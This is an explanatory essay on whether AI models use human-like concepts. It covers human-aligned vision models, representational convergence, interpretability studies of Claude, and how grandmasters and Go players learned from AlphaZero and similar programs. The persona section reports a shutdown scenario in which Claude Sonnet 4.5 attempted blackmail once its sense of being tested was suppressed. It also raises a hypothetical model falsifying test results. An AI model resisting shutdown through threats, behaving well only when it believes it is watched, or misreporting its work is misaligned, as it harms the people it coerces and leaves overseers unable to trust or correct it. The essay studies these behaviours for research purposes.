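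The researchers tried to correct this by training. They adjusted one large model, the teacher, until it reproduced human odd-one-out judgements about as well as possible, given how often people disagree. Human judgements are expensive to collect, so they had the teacher judge a great many sets of three photographs and trained other vision models to give similar answers with similar certainty.

They tested the models on new human judgements of three kinds. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

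| Choice | Models before training | Models after training | Estimated limit from human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among broadly different things | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| At the edge of a category | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

Models can exceed the human score because the correct answer is whatever most people chose, and individuals sometimes disagree with the majority. After training, the models were also less certain about the choices that took people longer.

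The training also helped with ordinary tasks. When a model had to learn a category from a single labelled picture, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 tests. A model that already groups lizards with other animals can more easily learn the category "animal" from a picture of one lizard. The models also did better when the test pictures came from different subgroups than the training pictures, and they scored up to 9.5 percentage points higher on photographs that models tend to misclassify.

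Here, a closer match with people improved the models' performance, whereas Michie and Johnston expected to give up some performance to make machines intelligible. The models were still not intelligible, because they could not give a reason for any answer.

The results also show that models do not automatically match human concepts. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro, which learn from both text and images. These did about as well as the better vision models or slightly better, but clearly worse than the models trained to match human judgements. Newer models may have closed the gap.

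### Whether capable models converge

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as models become more capable, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even when one learns from pictures and another from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis because the models would be converging on a single reality behind their different data. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the idea to brains. If people's brains approximate the same reality, a more capable model should also represent the world more as people do, even if no one designed it to.

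The evidence depends on how researchers compare models. One method takes an item, such as a robin, lists its ten nearest neighbours in each model, and counts how many appear on both lists. Another, centred kernel alignment, compares the pattern of similarities among all the items. Two models that both place robins close to sparrows, but place birds at different distances from furniture, would do well on the first test and less well on the second.

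Researchers often measure the similarity of two models by comparing every layer of one with every layer of the other and reporting the best match. Two models with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, but two with 40 layers each allow 1,600, so the best score can rise with size by chance alone. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) identified this problem in earlier scores. They shuffled the items to estimate how much similarity would arise by chance, then corrected for it. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the trend towards overall similarity then largely disappeared, but larger models still agreed more about which items were neighbours.

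The correction is now disputed too. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting a best-of-all-layers score can itself remove the overall trend. They conclude that it is still an open question whether models converge in their overall organisation.

A different objection comes from *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a study of language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The similarity between models was concentrated in the stages that process the input, and it was strongest on hard problems that the models got wrong. Untrained models, whose settings were still random, were more alike than trained ones, scoring 0.864 against 0.612. The paper concludes that the similarity left after training comes from shared designs and shared data. That conclusion is a little too strong, because training could remove one kind of similarity and create another.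 But the comparison shows that a high score may have nothing to do with concepts, since an untrained model has none.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming, but acknowledges that nobody agrees on what the models are converging towards. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that without a better account of what a representation is about, researchers who accept the convergence hypothesis may mistake accidental correlations for a shared picture of reality.

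Models could converge with one another without converging with people. Most of them learn from largely the same web pages by similar methods, so they could all arrive at the same non-human way of organising things. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that their vision models became more alike after they were trained to match human judgements, which suggests that the models had not been converging on people's way of organising things by themselves.

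### Concepts a model can put into words

Similarity scores cannot show whether a model uses a concept to reach its answer, so researchers have to change the concept inside the model and see whether the answer changes. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic did this, mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026).

They looked for activations that make a model likely to say a particular word, now or later. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activations there would change the activations at the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. They averaged this over a thousand texts:

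*J* = average of (change in final activations / small change in activations at this layer).

The model has a fixed table, *W*, that turns its final activations into a score for every word. For an activation *h* at an earlier layer, the researchers calculated *W* × *J* × *h*, with an additional step to adjust the scale. The highest scores give a short list of words that the activation tends to make the model output. Averaging picks out words the model could output in many situations, rather than those it is about to output in one.

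When the model processed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appeared on the list at the middle layers, although it is in neither the sentence nor the answer. The researchers swapped the part of the activation that represented "spider" with the part for "ant", and the model answered 6 instead of 8. Across 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5.

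A model can use the same representation to answer different kinds of questions. Replacing the representation of "France" with that of "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. This is close to how a person uses a concept. But across a range of subjects, the swap succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength.

About 25 of these word-like representations are typically active at a time. Together they account for no more than 10 percent of the variation in the activations at any layer, and the first third of the network has almost none. A signal that accounts for little of the variation can still have a large effect on the computation. When the researchers split the representation of a concept in two, the word-like part held only 6 or 7 percent of the variation. Swapping that part brought the new item into the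 model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, while swapping the rest did so in 5 percent.

The model does much of its skilled work outside this part. Gurnee and colleagues gave it a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in this part. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked, and could still detect an inserted French sentence.

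Another test used text with lines of a fixed length. The model broke its lines in about the right place, although no number appeared among the word-like representations. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same swap did not affect where the model broke its lines. Similarly, people can speak grammatically without being able to state the rules.

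When the researchers suppressed the ten strongest word-like representations at each point, the model could still classify reviews as positive or negative and answer multiple-choice questions. In the strongest version of the test, it lost nearly all its ability to answer questions like the one about the spider. It did better at mathematics when it could write out its steps, probably because it no longer had to hold them in its activations.

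When reasoning in several steps, the model seems to rely partly on concepts that people have words for, though nobody built them in. Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 using the intermediate results 21 and 42, as a person would. It may still calculate each number by an unfamiliar method, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it added 36 and 59.

The method looks only for concepts that match a single token, so it would miss an idea with no English name and can't tell us how many unfamiliar concepts a model has. Gurnee and colleagues used another technique to examine what the method leaves out, and found mostly grammar and low-level bookkeeping. They also say the method is incomplete and may miss some of the representations the model reasons with.

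### Whether the assistant's character is a front end

AI assistants apologise, sound pleased when they solve a problem and sometimes seem frustrated. One explanation is that their developers have added a friendly manner to a computation that has little in common with human thinking. Another is that the model produces this behaviour using human-like concepts, such as honesty and harm, which also guide its other actions. A user can rely on an assistant that seems conscientious to admit its mistakes only if the second explanation is right.

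Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model first learns to simulate many characters, because its training text is full of real and fictional people. Further training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The researchers compare the model to an actor or an author and the Assistant to a character in a story. On this view, it makes sense to reason about an assistant's psychology much as we would about a person's, and developers should add good examples of AI characters to the training text.

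The account explains some odd mistakes. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes how Claude once told Anthropic employees that it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. A model that drew its character from human writing might well describe itself as having a body.

But the model could have excellent concepts of human character without those concepts determining everything it does, just as an actor who plays a doctor needs to know what doctors are like but has his own reasons for being on stage. To show that the character explains the model's behaviour, Marks and colleagues would also have to show that little else does.

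In *LLMs roleplay characters*, one commentator on the account doubts that there is a coherent character to reason about, complaining that most companies specified only that the Assistant should be cheerful, helpful and unlikely to embarrass them, and left the model to work out what sort of person behaves like that. This is a good reason not to expect the Assistant to be as consistent as a real person. But the complaint assumes that the model fills the gaps with human ideas about personality, so it does not support the view that the computation is alien.

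The LessWrong page for *The persona selection model* includes the more confident claim that whatever classifies something as a sandwich inside the model probably does the same job as its counterpart in a person's brain. According to the same passage, concepts such as "virtuous" probably match less closely, because people disagree about them. The research on typicality suggests that even the claim about sandwiches needs testing.

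An assistant's character is like a front end in that a user can change it with a single instruction, such as "talk like a pirate", without changing the network's weights. But if changing the character also changes whether the model will help with a fraud, the character is part of the computation.

Some evidence suggests that models trained on human language already share human concepts. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of activity in models that control character traits. Gurnee and colleagues compared a model before and after it learned to be an assistant. Afterwards, reactions such as empathy or concern about safety appeared in its activations while it was still reading the user's message.

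Researchers also trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted, and representations of words such as "honest" appeared in its activations. When they removed those representations, most of the improvement disappeared. That would be hard to explain if the concepts affected only how the model talked.

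Another of their experiments shows why good character may not fully explain good behaviour. In a scenario set at a fictional company, Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It never attempted blackmail in 180 trials. When the researchers removed representations related to the idea that the situation was fake, it attempted blackmail in 13. It still refused in the great majority of trials, often on ethical grounds, but its earlier perfect record was partly due to its suspicion that it was being tested.

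Nearly all this evidence comes from one company's research on its own models, and the company sells an assistant with the character in question. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a model could carry out a well-practised bad behaviour without using the representations the researchers can read, just as it inserts line breaks without them.

A better test would strengthen or weaken a trait inside the model and observe how the model behaves on tasks where it has nobody to talk to. Suppose researchers strengthen honesty. If the assistant talks more candidly but still falsifies a test result when it edits a file alone, its character would mostly affect how it talks. If it also stops falsifying results, the concept of honesty would have some of the same effects on the model as it has on a person.

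Researchers could also describe an assistant's character to one group of people, tell another group only which behaviour its training rewarded, and ask both to predict what it will do in unfamiliar situations. If the second group predicted better, users would have reason to pay less attention to the character.

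## Whether people can learn the machine's concepts

A model that shares many human concepts may also use some that people lack. Michie and Johnston claimed that nobody can change people's mental structures, which would mean people could never learn those concepts. Practice can't remove the limits of human memory and calculation, but people acquire concepts all their lives. A child who learns "fraction" or a chess player who learns "zugzwang" gains no extra memory or speed, yet can solve problems that were too hard before.

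The premise is therefore false if taken literally. It is still uncertain whether people can learn concepts that machines have found through far more practice or calculation than any person could manage, and how long this takes.

### Chess masters and perfect tables

Complete endgame tables gave researchers an early way to measure how much chess masters had left to learn. Michie's doctoral student Timothy Niblett built one for king and rook against king and knight. *Validation of Machine-Oriented Strategies in Chess Endgames* (Niblett, 1982) defines correct play as never getting a worse result than the starting position allows, even if it takes longer than the best play. Niblett had expected masters to play this ending correctly, but found that even they had difficulty. He wrote that human play in simple endings generally is almost never the best possible and is often incorrect.

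Writing the masters' knowledge into a program did not solve the problem, because human chess concepts did not cover the ending. Ivan Bratko, another computer scientist, had written advice for the side with the knight. The advice led to mistakes, so he wrote a second version in 1979, which Niblett showed was also wrong. Niblett concluded that trying to reach a correct strategy through such patches led to a program that was hard to modify and "conceptually opaque".

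This shows what masters did not know, but not whether they could have learned it from the table. Browne's narrow success in his rematch against Thompson's table suggests that study helps, but a student who learns from a table must work out alone what the good moves have in common. In a lecture to a Canadian computing conference whose topics included "limits to human theory-construction", Michie (1989) went on to consider whether some solutions might be beyond people.

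### Finding new concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. It has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search that tries out possible continuations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could still accurately predict many human chess concepts from the network's activations. A player who wants to learn from AlphaZero can therefore start from concepts they already know.

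Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not already have, and then tried to teach them to four grandmasters. They treated a concept as a pattern in the activations that helps to account for a plan. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose in a position with a worse line that its search had considered. They gave each activation *z* a weight *v* and calculated

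score = *v*₁*z*₁ + *v*₂*z*₂ + *v*₃*z*₃ + …

The researchers wanted weights that gave the chosen line a higher score than the worse line at every step, with as many weights as possible set to zero. Suppose the network had only three activations, with values of 3, 1 and 5 in the chosen line and 1, 4 and 5 in the worse one. Weights of 1, 0 and 0 would give scores of 3 and 1, so the first activation alone is enough to tell the lines apart. A plan can also be good because it prevents something, so they looked for patterns that were weaker in the chosen line as well as those that were stronger.

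Many of the patterns they found were already familiar to chess players or applied to only one position. To remove the useless ones, the researchers first tested whether another program could learn them. For each pattern, they collected positions that illustrated it and took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in less than 20 percent of those positions. They trained this earlier version on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. This stage eliminated 97.6 percent of the patterns.

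Next they tested for novelty. They tried to rebuild each remaining pattern from the patterns in grandmasters' games, and then from those in AlphaZero's own games:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games.

They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games rebuilt it with the smaller error, no matter how many patterns they used. This removed another 27.1 percent, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both tests.

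The novelty test only measures what happens in games, and a grandmaster may understand an idea that rarely comes up in tournaments. The two sets of games also differed only modestly overall. In the layer that supplied many of the concepts, activations from human games varied in 7,857 independent ways and those from AlphaZero's games in 8,269, about 5 percent more. It is reasonable to call the concepts that passed the test unusual in human play, but harder to be sure that no person already understood them.

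### Teaching four grandmasters

The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each received puzzles for three or four concepts and had to find the best continuation. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and afterward solved new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. Nobody named or explained the concepts, so the grandmasters had to learn them from examples, as chess students often do.

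| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 correct out of 52 (25 percent) to 24 out of 51 (47 percent). They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

A puzzle for one concept shows what the grandmasters had to learn. The grandmaster wanted to move a bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward to attack a knight. Black advanced a pawn to drive the bishop away, and AlphaZero then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly pointless detour helps White because the pawn's advance weakens the defences around Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out better, a sacrifice that would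 lose if the pawn had not advanced. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept before seeing the solutions and two of four afterwards.

Players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens. The combination was new, as was the willingness to consider it in a position where players' principles favor other moves. Schut and colleagues suggest that people learn which ideas belong in which positions and stop looking for others, while AlphaZero gives less weight to the value of the pieces and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other.

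The researchers call the study a proof of concept. It had no control group, so we don't know how much the players would have improved after studying ordinary puzzles of the same difficulty. The second set of puzzles may have been easier than the first. The players may also have learned only to expect strange-looking moves, although world champions look for such moves anyway.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than the paper suggests. It reports an average improvement of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. But the results were eight rises, three ties and two falls, for a net gain of 11 puzzles, and the usual calculation for such results gives a standard error of at least 0.3. The improvement is probably still real, but it is much less certain.

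It is also hard to say whether the players learned a concept. They could apply something they had learned to new positions, which is part of having a concept. But the researchers admit that it is unclear exactly what the positions for a concept have in common, and their own descriptions are only attempts to put it into words. A grandmaster who has learned to find such moves might be no better than Thompson at explaining them.

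### What professional Go players learned

A larger body of evidence comes from the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, using moves that broke with long tradition. AlphaGo calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would play its most famous move. Programs of similar strength became freely available the next year, and professionals began to train with them.

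Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. The players' decisions seemed to improve after superhuman Go programs appeared, and the improvement was associated with more moves that nobody had played before in the same situation.

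Other research supports the view that the programs caused the improvement. According to the review *Computers and chess masters*, the quality of professional moves was fairly stable until early 2017, then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones. The review also reports that Korean army players who had no access to the new software did not improve significantly, while players with access did. The comparison is imperfect because soldiers may also have less time to practise, but it makes a general improvement in teaching or talent a less likely explanation.

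This does not show whether the players learned concepts or copied moves. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* compared a strong program's choices with the moves people made in 300 years of games. Agreement increased over time, and rose steeply after 2017. The paper raises the possibility that people are copying the program's solutions. Copying is easiest in the opening, where the same positions recur and a player can memorise good replies. A move that is new to the human record does not prove understanding either, because a professional may have copied it from a program.

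The best way to test whether professionals have learned new concepts or only memorised moves would be to give them unfamiliar positions, without a computer, and ask for both a move and a reason. If they have only memorised moves, they should do no better than players of the same standard did before 2017. Learning new concepts should let them find good moves and agree with one another about why those moves are good.

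### A strategy people learned in minutes

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, ran an experiment that made copying individual moves useless. They recruited 1,155 people online and had them make ten moves through a network of linked points. Each link gained or lost points. A player who always took the best immediate reward could earn up to 200 points a move, or 2,000 in all. The best strategy was to accept three losses of 50 points, which led to links worth 400 each:

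3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650.

People rarely found this strategy because they avoided the losses. In 15 human-only groups, one of 600 participants discovered it. A learning program found it within five minutes by practising on a thousand networks.

In another 15 groups, the first generation included three copies of the program. Each person in the next generation chose a player from the previous one, mostly by score, watched that player solve four networks and then tried the same ones. They then solved new networks, and the following generation could learn from those solutions. Only the first generation contained machines, so anyone after the second generation had to learn from other people. Nobody saw the same network in two rounds, so players had to learn the general strategy.

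In nine of the 15 groups, people passed the strategy down to the last generation, and in the other six it died out. About 30 to 50 percent of the people in each later generation also wrote that it was worth accepting losses, although nobody had told them so and they knew that later players would not see what they wrote. These people could give a reason for their moves, but the grandmasters' scores don't show whether the grandmasters could. They also learned the strategy quickly, since the median participant finished the whole study in under 14 minutes.

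But the strategy is easy to put into words, and most people already know that a small loss now can lead to a larger gain later. They needed to learn that this applied here. The researchers had also adjusted the task until it was hard to solve but easy to teach. In pilot experiments, people found simple strategies without help, and could not learn or pass on strategies that required long, exact sequences of moves. Brinkmann and colleagues cite AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, as a real example of a machine whose discoveries have not yet given people new intuitions.

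People can learn from machines most easily when the machine uses ideas they already have in a new way. Trials of machine-learned rules for the Island Game are consistent with this, since long explanations made people play worse. There is much less evidence that people can learn concepts they cannot build from familiar ones.

### New words and shared lessons

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and machines have different concepts and need new words to communicate about them. Some would name human concepts that people want to teach machines, and others would name machine concepts that people need to learn. A useful word would be general enough to apply in many situations but precise enough to tell the listener something.

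"Zugzwang" is a word of this kind in chess. Learners still need examples, but a name lets them ask about an idea without describing the whole pattern each time. A grandmaster could point to a position and ask whether it is another case of the same idea, and a teacher could correct a wrong guess.

Hewitt and colleagues demonstrated the proposal by teaching a language model two new words, one that controlled the length of its answers and one that made them more varied. Both words stand for things people already understood, so the demonstration shows that a model can learn a new word for a human concept. Teaching people a new word for a machine's concept is harder. Researchers could test whether the teaching worked by having a person and a machine separately sort the same new cases, before and after the person learns the word. If they agreed much more often afterward, the person would have learned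 at least which cases the machine's concept covers.

Conversation could help with this. Schut and colleagues suggest letting grandmasters play their own moves against AlphaZero to see how it replies. A player who doubts the bishop's detour could move the bishop straight to its final square, try the queen sacrifice and watch it fail, whereas the printed solution shows only that AlphaZero chose another move. A language model could go further by asking the player to predict the next move, identifying a misunderstanding and choosing an easier position. Its explanations might still be wrong, so the lesson should be judged by whether the learner's predictions improve rather than whether the learner found it convincing.

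In a good conversation, the machine should be able to change too. Suppose a program reports a possible tumour on a chest scan and marks the shadow that triggered the warning. The doctor replies that the shadow comes from a pacemaker wire. If the program withdraws the warning and stops making the same mistake with other patients, it has learned from her. On another scan, it may mark a faint pattern that she has never associated with disease, and she may start to look for it, in which case each has adopted part of the other's way of classifying scans.

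Agreement between a doctor and a program would not, alone, show that either had learned anything true. A program that changes its answer whenever the doctor objects would soon agree with her mistakes. A doctor who is tired, or impressed by the program's record, might defer to it just as easily. Someone has to compare what they agreed on with later evidence, such as a biopsy. Chess players can test an idea quickly because bad ideas lose games, but a doctor may wait years to find out whether a pattern mattered.

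### Who should have to adapt

A grandmaster has good reason to learn from a machine. Studying chess is the job, a new idea may win games for years, and nobody is harmed if a lesson goes badly. A patient with ten minutes to decide about an operation is in a very different position, as is an operator with seconds to decide whether an alarm is false. Either may be frightened or tired, and probably did not choose the system.

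The argument for changing the machine is strongest for people like these. The developer can do the work once, while every user would have to learn separately. If 100,000 patients each spent an hour learning how a diagnostic program groups diseases, the total would be about 50 years of full-time work. People who are too ill to learn, or who don't speak the language of the lesson well, would be unable to question decisions about their own care. It also seems unfair for a hospital or a company to save money with an opaque system and leave its users to figure it out.

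A machine that used only concepts people already had could not teach them new ones. If designers had required AlphaZero to choose every plan by the principles in chess textbooks, it might never have found the queen sacrifice. A medical program limited to the categories doctors use now might miss a disease that nobody has named. People who learn the machine's concepts also depend on it less. In Brinkmann and colleagues' experiment, people were still using the strategy several generations after the program was gone.

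Different people can do the learning in different cases. Specialists can study a new concept over months, test it against evidence and decide whether it deserves a name. They can then teach it to the doctors who will use it, and a doctor can explain to a patient, in familiar words, what it means for the operation. An operator can learn before starting work, as pilots do, but should not have to learn anything during an emergency, so designers have to supply warnings the operator already understands and a safe way to stop or take over.

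A model's concepts are worth learning only if they last long enough. The rules of chess will be the same next year, but a company may replace its model in a few months, and the new model may group cases differently. Developers who ask professionals to learn a model's concepts should therefore check whether each new version still uses them, and pay to retrain the professionals if it does not.
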